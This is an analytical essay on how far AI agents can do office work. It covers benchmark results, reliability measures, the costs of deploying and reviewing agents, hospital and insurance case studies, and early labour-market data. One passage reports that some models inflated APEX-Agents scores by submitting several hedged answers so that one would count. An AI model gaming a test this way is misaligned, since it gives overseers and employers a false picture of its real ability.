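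Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied that higher productivity normally lowers prices and raises real incomes. He argued that total demand would collapse only if wages collapsed and owners left their profits unspent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). If companies try to automate too much at once, Flight also expects computing costs to rise until people are cheaper for some tasks. Johnson (2026) adds in *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?* that firms with fewer customers would cut their spending on AI.

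Flight's reply makes Citrini's crash look unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee jobs for the people laid off. Owners may spend their profits on chips and data centres, which would support total demand but employ few former office workers. Johnson's brake would take effect only after many people had lost their jobs, and firms with falling sales may also turn to AI to cut costs.

In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". Something similar could happen gradually to office workers, without a crash or even high unemployment, if most of them found new jobs at lower pay and the owners of AI kept most of the gains.

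## How much of an office job agents can do unaided

The "alarmed" and the "patient" disagree about how soon agents will be able to do office work alone. Researchers test how much agents can already do by giving them professional work and comparing the results with people's work. In early 2026 the best models matched professionals on most single tasks but failed at nearly all complete freelance projects, so each side could cite a test in its favour.

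### Single tasks and whole projects

OpenAI's GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, in industries such as finance, government and health care. The model gets written instructions and has to produce work such as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an expert in the field then compares the model's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. In early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 won or tied 83 per cent of these comparisons. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for its later model, GPT-6 Astra.

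The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses complete freelance projects instead. Epoch AI counts 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its finished work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a paying client would accept it.

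When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 4 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest scores, from July 2026. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent.

Some of this improvement came from a better set-up. The researchers gave each agent up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work like a demanding client, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to 150 dollars per project, not far below the median price of the human work.

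Many of the failures look good at first. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier AI models did, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed.

### A simulated bank, consultancy and law firm

In most offices, the information for a task is scattered across files and emails. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes a test, APEX-Agents, that comes closer to these conditions. Professionals from firms such as Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Latham & Watkins spent five to ten days creating the files for each imaginary project, then wrote tasks for an investment banking analyst, a management consultant or a corporate lawyer. The agent gets the files and the software a person would use.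 Another AI model checks its work against the professionals' criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets every criterion on its first attempt.

In July 2026 Mercor's researchers found that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to the same question, since only one had to be right. A banker valuing a company can't hand in one version based on the mean and another based on the median. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised test of 240 tasks that gives no credit for hedged answers. Claude Fable 5.1 led it in September with 68.6 per cent. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4 per cent, with a margin of error of 4.3 points.

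Scores from AI judges need some caution. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D model, and agents are still poor at using the software this requires. Mercor's tasks are easier to judge because each has one correct answer. Bennett and colleagues compared Mercor's judge with hand-labelled results and found it more accurate than the average human grader. But it wrongly rejected 8 per cent of correct items, so Mercor's scores may be slightly too low.

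### Why the scores were so far apart

| Test | Best score in early 2026 | Newest score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 83 per cent | None for GPT-6 Astra |
| Remote Labor Index | 4 per cent | 15.8 per cent (July) |
| APEX-Agents | 24 per cent | 82.4 per cent (revised test) |

The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on the index's freelance projects were about the same, or slightly higher, for projects that took people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, but failed at jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

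The type of work better explains the difference in results between GDPval and the freelance projects. GDPval tasks mostly end in documents and spreadsheets, which a model can produce by writing text and code. Many freelance projects end in a 3D model, a film or a sound recording, so the agent has to operate graphical software and judge the result by eye or ear. The standard is also different. An expert who compares two reports can prefer the one with a small mistake, but a client can't use an advertisement if the animation doesn't match the voiceover.

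Agents now complete about four-fifths of the tasks drawn from the work of bankers, consultants and lawyers, up from a quarter. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the revised test specifies its tasks more clearly, which raised scores overall. The figure of 15.8 per cent for freelance projects is probably out of date too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7 per cent for the company's previous model, which took almost twice as long per task. Better computer use should help with the projects on which agents were weakest.

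For most office workers, Mercor's test is the better guide. A low score on the Remote Labor Index should reassure an animator more than a claims handler. But Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in all three tests are well defined and relatively self-contained. They conclude that high scores would not mean AI can automate a whole digital profession. Mercor also sells similar tasks as training data, so scores on its test may rise faster than agents' performance in ordinary offices.

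Another dispute is whether AI takes over tasks in sudden jumps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. Models mostly improved across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt gains on a few. This suggests that workers may get some warning, but broad progress can still be fast, as Mercor's scores show.

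### What a time horizon of 27 hours means

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks agents can handle. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50 per cent.

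Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. They estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails at about half of assignments of that length, which is more than three working days, so an employer couldn't necessarily leave it alone for that long. Employers would want to know the horizon at 99 per cent success, but METR doesn't report one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

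METR also found in earlier work that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Its November update therefore included tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at such tasks. METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar".

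OpenAI has found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and more checkable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work. For Google, the ratio is 41. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on other tests. It is still believable that horizons are longer on METR's tasks, which makes a time horizon a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone in an office.

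### Ability and reliability

An agent that can do a task may still fail at it often. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but only four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. An employer would care more about how many tasks it solved reliably.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts:

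- **Consistency:** the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and software faults.
- **Predictability:** its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and is lower when it is wrong.
- **Safety:** its failures do little harm.

To measure consistency, they run each task several times, calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the result over all tasks. Suppose one agent always completes nine of ten tasks and always fails the tenth, while another has a 90 per cent chance of completing each task. Both succeed 90 per cent of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.8², or 0.64. An employer can give the first agent the nine tasks and keep a person for the tenth, but somebody has to check all of the second agent's work.

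The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions and deliberately made some of the software fail. Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Many models coped well with software faults but did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

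Kapoor and Narayanan both co-wrote the study, and its result suits their view that change will be slow. The tests are also small, and the newest models included were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The distinction still matters whichever side is right, because an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks may be a useful assistant, but Rabanser and colleagues would not accept it as an autonomous system.

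More recently, Bennett and colleagues had agents attempt each of Mercor's tasks four times. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, solving 56.3 per cent of them on all four attempts. At the time, no model solved more than 68.6 per cent on a single attempt. A model with a 68.6 per cent chance of solving each task would solve only about 22 per cent (0.686⁴) on all four attempts. GPT-6 Astra did much better than that because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

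When an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, it is easier to divide work between agents and people, but only if someone can tell in advance which tasks will go wrong. The obvious guide would be the agent's own confidence, which Rabanser and colleagues found had become more accurate on average. On the general tasks, however, it was no better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones, and in some of the newest models it was worse.

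### How errors add up over 20 steps

Small error rates at each step add up over a long task. If a task has *n* independent steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing correctly is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete a 20-step task correctly about 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it would succeed about 36 per cent of the time.

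People make mistakes too, which is why offices have reviewers and second signatures. An agent can also check its work. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and catches and corrects a share *d* of its errors, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*).

| Success per step | No checking | Catches half its errors | Catches 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
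| 95 per cent | 36 per cent | 60 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent | 90 per cent | 96 per cent |

An agent that makes five times as many mistakes as one that never checks its work, but catches 80 per cent of them, is just as dependable. So the simple calculation can make long tasks look much harder than they are.

A test that shows for certain whether the final result is right helps even more. An agent with a 36 per cent chance of success could then keep trying, and five independent attempts would give it about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Agents can run code to see whether it works, but they have no equivalent test for a memo that recommends closing a branch, which helps explain why they are so far ahead in programming.

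Real errors are rarely independent, however. If an agent has misunderstood which currency a contract uses, it may repeat the mistake in all five attempts and again when it checks them. A separate critic helps, as it did on the Remote Labor Index, where agents tended to overrate their own work. But a critic built on the same model may miss the same errors. Some steps also can't be repeated. An agent can recalculate a refund repeatedly, but once it has paid the customer, correcting an overpayment means asking for the money back.

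Accountants do this kind of long, connected work when they close a company's books each month. Mercor's *Model releases* reported at the launch of an accounting test in 2026 that no frontier model could do this reliably. But accounts contain many totals that have to agree, so agents may improve faster at accounting than at work where mistakes are harder to detect.

### What the tests leave out

In one example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of agents on American tax work, a woman named Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax purposes. The agent correctly answers that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to 250,000 dollars of gains, but it doesn't mention that she will lose the tax break if she sells after about the end of August 2027. A good adviser would have warned her about this deadline,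 which she didn't ask about because she didn't know it existed.

Tests can include some unstated context of this kind. Mercor hides a firm's preferences in old emails and spreadsheets, and tells agents that they may find useful information there. Bennett and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93 per cent of runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15 per cent, although both did much better when they looked. Developers can probably train models to search more often. Context that nobody has written down, such as which client never reads past the first page, is harder to test for.

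The main tests also don't measure learning on the job. A new employee may be slow in the first week, but by the sixth month will know the firm's habits and have stopped repeating early mistakes. Agents start each task afresh in these tests, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would improve with experience. A low score may also understate what agents could do in a job, where an employer could give them notes from earlier work.

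Agents in these tests also don't have to deal with colleagues who disagree about what they want, forget to reply or have reasons to withhold information. Nor do they have to answer for the result months later, which is partly a matter of liability and which a better model can't fix. These omissions matter less for a clerk who processes forms than for a manager, so the tests probably come closest to measuring the jobs that are already easiest to automate.

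A trial in real jobs would give stronger evidence of whether an agent can hold one. Employers could pick a few hundred ordinary posts in advance, give half to agents and half to new recruits, and compare their work over six months. Both groups would have the same inbox, access to colleagues and changing workload, and nobody would rewrite the tasks to suit the agents. Employers would have to count mistakes discovered later and all the time other staff spent helping. If the agents did as much work as the recruits, made as few serious mistakes and needed less help over time, it would be hard to deny that they could do those jobs.

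## What it takes to put an agent in a worker's place

An agent that can do a job still needs access to the employer's records, permission to act in its systems and somebody to answer for its mistakes. The "patient" expect arranging all this to take years, while the "alarmed" expect agents and start-ups to do it quickly. Economists have done little research on this. In *LAIbor Economics*, a set of lecture slides, Autor (2026) asks whether firms have to reorganise to adopt AI and answers that "we know almost nothing about this so far". The best evidence comes from people who have built agents for real workplaces.

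### One hospital agent, from trial to daily use

Immunotherapy, a cancer treatment that works through the immune system, can have dangerous side effects. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, research coordinators look for these side effects by reading patients' notes. *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads the notes instead. It proposes a severity grade, cites its evidence and passes both to a person, who signs off on the result.

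Like much office work, the work consists of reading files, applying a standard and recording a decision. Writing prompts and developing the model took less than 20 per cent of the team's effort, and the rest went on getting the agent to work in the hospital. Walsh reports in *5 ‘heavy lifts’ of deploying AI agents* that Katherine Kellogg, one of the lead authors, expects fields such as retail to need less of this effort.

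**Recording how people do the work.** *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, recommends mapping the current process, including its exceptions and handovers, so that a firm doesn't automate work it has misunderstood. The hospital team had planned to analyse notes in real time, but then found that staff had 96 hours to register a patient. A daily run was enough, and an existing research database could supply the notes.

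Connecting data and old software was the team's biggest engineering problem. The hospital's central database stripped the formatting from notes to save space, which changed how they looked to the people who later read them. AI vendors also changed their tools so often that the team had to rebuild parts of the system every few months. In an ordinary office, customer records and support tickets may sit in separate systems with conflicting information. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a customer's record but fails to add the matching comment to the ticket.

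**Granting permissions.** The hospital team first worked in an isolated copy of the data. It gave the agent an account for new patients' notes only after the agent had done well enough on old ones. Companies also need controls that an agent can't get around. If two people have to approve a payment, an agent with access to both people's accounts could approve it twice.

The team spent about six months preparing test notes with known answers. Two people labelled each note and an oncologist settled disagreements, so that the team could tell the agent's mistakes from errors in the labels. Coordinators then tried the agent on old research data. After that, it ran for three months in "silent mode", in which the team checked its alerts but didn't show them to other clinicians.

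**Handling exceptions and arranging review.** In the tests on old notes, the agent's sensitivity was 0.84 and its precision 0.95. At those rates, it would find 84 of every 100 patients with side effects and raise about four false alarms. A person who checked only the alerts would catch the false alarms but not the 16 missed patients. To find any of them, someone has to read at least a sample of the notes the agent didn't flag.

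**Assigning responsibility.** *The Integrator Advantage* suggests a one-page charter that lists what the agent may and may not do, how to shut it down and who owns it. The owner comes from the business side, not the IT department, and is also accountable for the quality of the agent's work, so deploying an agent adds a duty to somebody's job.

**Monitoring.** The hospital team found that it had to keep testing indefinitely because the underlying models were updated every month. Even a better model can cause problems, because developers have tuned their instructions and checks to the old one.

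Someone has to redraw the remaining jobs, deciding who handles the exceptions, who checks the agent's work and how many people the employer still needs. This is the stage at which an agent can replace a worker, and few deployments had reached it in 2025.

### What developers reported in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the developers of 86 agents in use or in pilots. In 68 per cent of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a preset sequence of steps. Some agents could only read data, so an engineer had to carry out their recommendations. About half of the agents served the company's own employees, partly because mistakes do less damage inside the company and colleagues are around to notice them.

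The study gives a useful picture of how careful developers were, but its percentages are rough. Many respondents came from the researchers' networks, and only 31 answered the question about how they check their agents' work. The data also end in November 2025, before most of the growth in agent use, so developers may have loosened some of these limits since.

Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38 per cent of the developers. Compliance was the top priority for 17 per cent and governance for only 3 per cent. This counts against the view that organisations are the main obstacle. However, developers are likely to notice technical problems first, and their agents had already been approved by anyone who could have blocked them. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) instead stresses data, access, compliance, governance and adoption. It advises firms to resolve these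 issues for AI that only makes suggestions before they let an agent act alone.

### Which stages agents can shorten

*A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) draws on deployments in several organisations in which AI systems helped to build and improve the agents' workflows. How much time this saves probably varies a lot by stage:

| Stage | What an agent can speed up | What remains slow |
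|---|---|---|
| Recording the work | Summarising manuals and logs | Learning what staff do differently from the manual |
| Connecting data and software | Writing and testing code | Getting access and deciding which record is right |
| Granting permissions | Drafting the rules | Getting approval |
| Building tests | Writing cases and suggesting labels | Agreeing on the right answers |
| Handling exceptions | Sorting cases by type | Deciding the unusual ones |
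| Arranging review | Checking work before a person sees it | Reading what the agent may have missed |
| Assigning responsibility | Very little | Finding someone who will accept it |
| Monitoring | Rerunning tests after an update | Deciding whether a change matters |
| Redrawing jobs | Comparing possible plans | Getting people to agree to one |

Coding is the clearest gain. Testing is more complicated. If one AI labels the cases used to test another, a good score may mean only that both make the same mistakes. The three months of silent running would also be hard to shorten, because the team had to wait for new patients.

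Faster coding therefore helps most where a firm already has clean data and a manager with the authority to change the process.

### The cost of checking

Whether all this effort pays off depends heavily on how long people spend checking the results. Suppose a case takes a person 60 minutes. With an agent, a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each case and has to redo 10 per cent of them from scratch:

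time saved per case = 60 − 15 − (0.10 × 60) = 39 minutes

At $60 an hour, that is worth $39. A system that costs $300,000 to build pays for itself after about 7,700 cases, before running costs. The result changes a lot with the kind of work:

| Type of work | Review time | Cases redone | Saving per case | Cases to recover $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 15 minutes | 10 per cent | $39 | 7,700 |
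| Routine, agent makes no mistakes | 15 minutes | None | $45 | 6,700 |
| Routine, quicker to check | 5 minutes | 10 per cent | $49 | 6,100 |
| Varied | 30 minutes | 30 per cent | $12 | 25,000 |
| Very varied | 40 minutes | 35 per cent | −$1 | Never |

In this example, cutting the review of each case from 15 minutes to five adds $10 to the saving, whereas removing all the agent's mistakes but keeping the 15-minute review adds only $6. An employer may therefore gain more from an agent that shows its evidence clearly enough to speed up the review than from one that is slightly more accurate.

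The number of cases matters just as much. An insurer with 20,000 routine cases a year recovers its money in less than five months, while a department with 500 needs more than 15 years, by which time the software will be long obsolete. If monitoring and repairs also cost $100,000 a year, the savings on the first 2,600 or so cases each year only cover that upkeep, so the small department loses money every year.

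The calculation should also include mistakes that the reviewer misses. If 2 per cent of cases contain one, and each costs an average of $500 to fix, the saving falls by $10 per case. In work where a mistake can cost $50,000, losses at the same error rate would be many times the saving.

The incentive to automate is strong for a large team doing routine work. If ten people each handle 1,800 one-hour cases a year, automation would save a total of 11,700 hours a year, equivalent to six and a half full-time posts. The system would pay for itself in about five months. But many office workers do varied work and handle few cases of any one kind.

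A software company can get round this by selling the same agent to many employers. *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, by Krass, summarises research by Neil Thompson and Martin Fleming of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that makes this point. Suppose 50 customers share half of the $300,000, which covers development, and each spends the other half connecting the agent to its own systems. Each customer then pays $153,000 and breaks even after about 3,900 cases. Connecting the agent makes up nearly all of that cost, so cheaper models would hardly help.

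### Checking only some of the cases

An employer can save more by reviewing only the doubtful cases, if the agent can identify them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records. Each agent gave an answer and a level of confidence in it. The researchers then calculated how many answers a clinician would have to review to provide good statistical evidence that at least 76 per cent of the final results were right.

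GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 per cent of the time on its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5 per cent. But GPT-5.4 needed human review in 39.2 per cent of cases, compared with 29.6 per cent for Sonnet 5. On 1,000 cases, that is 96 extra reviews, or 24 hours of work at 15 minutes each, so an employer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the more expensive system.

The 76 per cent target is far too low for most offices. A payroll with a quarter of the salaries wrong, for example, would be unacceptable. A higher target would normally require more review. The study is most useful for comparing agents. It also adds to the evidence from Rabanser and colleagues that how well an agent identifies its likely errors can matter as much as its average score.

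### Why automating one step at a time saves so little

Many firms give AI one step of a case rather than the whole case, and leave the rest of the process unchanged. Peyman Shahidi and his co-authors explain in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* why this often disappoints.

In their model, a worker instructs the AI, checks the result and tries again if it is wrong. If one attempt takes *t* minutes of the worker's time and succeeds with probability *q*, the step takes *t*/*q* minutes on average. The AI can also do several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain. The worker then checks only the last step, but every step has to succeed:

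time for a chain = *t* of the last step ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

The paper gives an example with three steps, which could be the parts of an analyst's report:

| Step | By hand | One attempt with AI | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the figures | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 95 per cent |
| Reconcile them | 6 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 30 per cent |
| Write the summary | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 90 per cent |

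The report takes 39 minutes by hand. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives only the summary to AI, and the total falls to 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps in a chain, the worker needs 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The chain cuts the time by 60 per cent instead of 9 per cent, even though the AI usually fails at the middle step.

This assumes the worker can tell from the finished summary, within four minutes, that the figures behind it are wrong. That is optimistic for office work, where a report can read well but use the wrong data. If a proper check took 12 minutes, the chain would take about 47 minutes, longer than doing everything by hand.

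The order of the steps matters too. In another of the paper's examples, a process has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. AI saves no time if they alternate, but if the two easier steps are next to each other, it can do both with a single check, and the total falls from 28 minutes to about 24. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham reports that the researchers compared teachers with tutors. A teacher prepares material in advance, so AI can do several steps together, whereas a tutor has to keep responding to the student.

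Better AI may therefore have little effect for a while and then a large one. In the paper's two-step example, AI quality is rated from 0 to 1. As quality rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the firm uses AI only for the easier step, and the total time falls from 11.7 to 10.4 minutes. At about 0.92, chaining both steps becomes worthwhile, and by 0.95 the total time has fallen to 7.4 minutes. Even if AI's abilities rise as smoothly as Mertens and colleagues found, workers could experience the change as a jump.

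### What changes when the employer redraws the job

In all these examples the worker's job and wage stay the same, so the firm gains only the time saved. In the model, the changes are larger when the employer can also change which tasks each job includes. The model assumes that pay depends on all the skills a job requires, including those the worker uses for only part of the day.

Suppose a worker spends half an hour per case on analysis and half an hour on letters. The employer pays $60 an hour, $40 for the analytical skill and $20 for the rest, so a case costs $60. AI then reduces the analysis to ten minutes of checking, which needs a skill worth only $10 an hour. Each case now takes 40 minutes. It costs $40 if the job stays the same at $60 an hour, or $20 if the employer redefines the job and hires someone at $30 an hour.

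The saving doubles, but the second half comes entirely from lower pay. Employers can't easily halve a current employee's wage, so they may wait until that person leaves. This is another reason any effect on jobs may lag behind automation.

The researchers tested the chaining part of the theory by combining Anthropic's records of how people use Claude with ordered lists of tasks. One set of lists came from companies that had documented 525 groups of business processes. For the other, an AI model put the tasks of each American occupation in order. In both sets, the tasks people use AI for tended to come one after another. Among similar tasks, those next to tasks that involved AI were also more likely to involve it themselves.

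This fits the theory, but it may also be that people use AI for similar tasks, which are often next to each other. The evidence also doesn't cover redrawn jobs, since the researchers judged that too little time had passed to observe them. In an earlier draft, *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (2025), Demirer, Horton and colleagues warned that demand for labour could shift abruptly once restructuring becomes worthwhile.

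### How many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of AI use vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from Stanford University, puts the share of businesses that do at about 20 per cent. Later figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put it at a quarter.

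This measure counts every firm equally, whatever its size, so it understates how many people work at firms that use AI. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods and services. It now asks about any use, so part of the apparent growth since then comes from the new question. A firm also counts as a user whether it has one chatbot subscription or a thousand agents.

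Far fewer companies report a meaningful financial result. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect, however small, on their operating profit, and that share was no longer rising. The two surveys covered different sets of firms, so their figures don't show that more companies profit from AI than use it.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring substitution. In July 2026 Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten common office tasks. One in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, reported by 7.1 per cent of respondents, followed by reading documents and maintaining records.

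This shows that work is moving from people to AI, but not how much. Someone who no longer asks a colleague for one chart a month counts the same as someone who no longer hires a freelancer. The colleague may also have plenty of other work.

Workers in the survey used 66 per cent of AI outputs with no more than minor changes, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5 per cent. By comparison, the 10 per cent in the break-even example looks reasonable, or even pessimistic. But people choose which tasks to give to AI, and an agent that had to take every case would probably fail more often. The survey also found that about one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before.

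The time savings are still modest for most users. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of workers who had recently used AI said they would have needed less than one extra hour without it, and 31 per cent said one to two. For someone who works 40 hours a week, two hours is 5 per cent of working time.

### Did 95 per cent of organisations get no return?

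A much-quoted 2025 report from Project NANDA, a group at MIT, seems to show that nearly all this investment fails. Krass repeats its finding that 95 per cent of organisations got no return on their spending on generative AI, which he puts at nearly $40 billion. *Five Takeaways from MIT’s “State of AI in Business”* instead says that roughly 95 per cent of pilot projects fail to deliver business value.

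These claims are different. Suppose 100 companies each run 20 pilots, and one pilot at each company succeeds. Then 95 per cent of the pilots have failed, but every company has a working system, and a single large success could pay for all the failures. If the same 100 successes were all at five companies, 95 per cent of the companies would have got nothing for their money.

The report's method can't support a precise figure for either version. The report described its findings as preliminary, and according to Pan and colleagues it relied on the views of business executives, not audited accounts. Executives may not know how much a tool saved, especially if employees use the time for other work. Some projects had also probably not had time to pay off, since even the hospital's agent needed more than nine months of labelling and silent running.

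The report does support a weaker claim, that many companies had spent money on AI by mid-2025 without a visible financial result. McKinsey's later figure also supports this, though it is far less dramatic. Models have improved so much since the report came out that the 95 per cent is not a reliable failure rate for AI agents in late 2026. A failed pilot is also poor evidence that a job is safe, because the employer may try again with a better model and the data it has already cleaned up.

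### How far three deployments have gone

The hospital's agent did well enough in silent mode that the team began to introduce it for registering patients. The hospital is also considering it for sorting patients who need urgent care, which would spread the original cost over more cases. The agent can go through hundreds of notes in minutes, work that takes coordinators hours or days, but a person still signs off the results. So far the agent has greatly changed how coordinators spend their time, but there is no evidence that the hospital needs fewer of them.

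One team in the study by Pan and colleagues built an agent that helps clinicians get health insurers to approve treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. A second model scores its answers, and experts check the doubtful ones and a sample of the rest. The team may learn of a mistake only much later, when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money. The agent takes over paperwork, which isn't the main part of a clinician's job, so it saves time without making any clinician redundant.

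Allianz has gone furthest. In 2025, software alone handled almost half of its German pet insurance claims, though a person still approves its spoiled-food payouts in Australia. Both types of claim are fairly small and frequent, so a mistake costs little and the development cost is spread over many claims. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how many claims handlers it employed before and after automation.

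All three employers kept people where a mistake would be expensive or hard to notice. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the hospital would still need to find the patients its agent missed. The pet insurance case suggests that an employer can quickly drop human review once it decides that the occasional wrong payment costs less than checking every claim.

### Signs that the effort is falling

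If deployment is getting easier, newer projects should need less than the hospital's four hours of implementation for each hour of model work. A lower ratio would be evidence of this only if implementation took less time, since a team could also lower the ratio by spending longer on the model. Firms should be able to switch to a new model in days, without months of new tests. We should also see developers letting agents take far more than ten steps before a person intervenes, and people reviewing a smaller share of cases without a rise in serious mistakes.

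The most important sign for office workers would be the automation of low-volume work. A $300,000 system has to replace more than four years of one person's work to break even. If the price fell to $30,000 and the savings per case stayed the same, it would break even after about 770 cases, or roughly five months of one person's work. Employers could then afford to build an agent for a single post, even for many of the varied jobs that are now too expensive to automate.

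## What payroll and survey data show about exposed workers

If AI is replacing office workers, employment in the most exposed occupations should have fallen behind employment in the others. Economists have looked for such a gap since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the United States, they find little sign of one among experienced workers, but several studies find that people in their early twenties have more trouble getting into exposed jobs. Economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

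### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

Most of these studies rank occupations by exposure to AI, usually with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and compare how employment has changed at the top and bottom of the ranking. If the number of young accounts clerks falls by 5 per cent in three years while the number of young nurses rises by 5 per cent, employment of the clerks has fallen by about 10 per cent relative to the nurses. This comparison assumes that, without AI, the number of clerks would have grown at the same rate as the number of nurses.

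This comparison is valid only if nothing else affected the two groups differently, and several things probably did. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* adds that exposed occupations may differ from others in how well they suit remote work, how much tariffs affect them and how many immigrants they employ.

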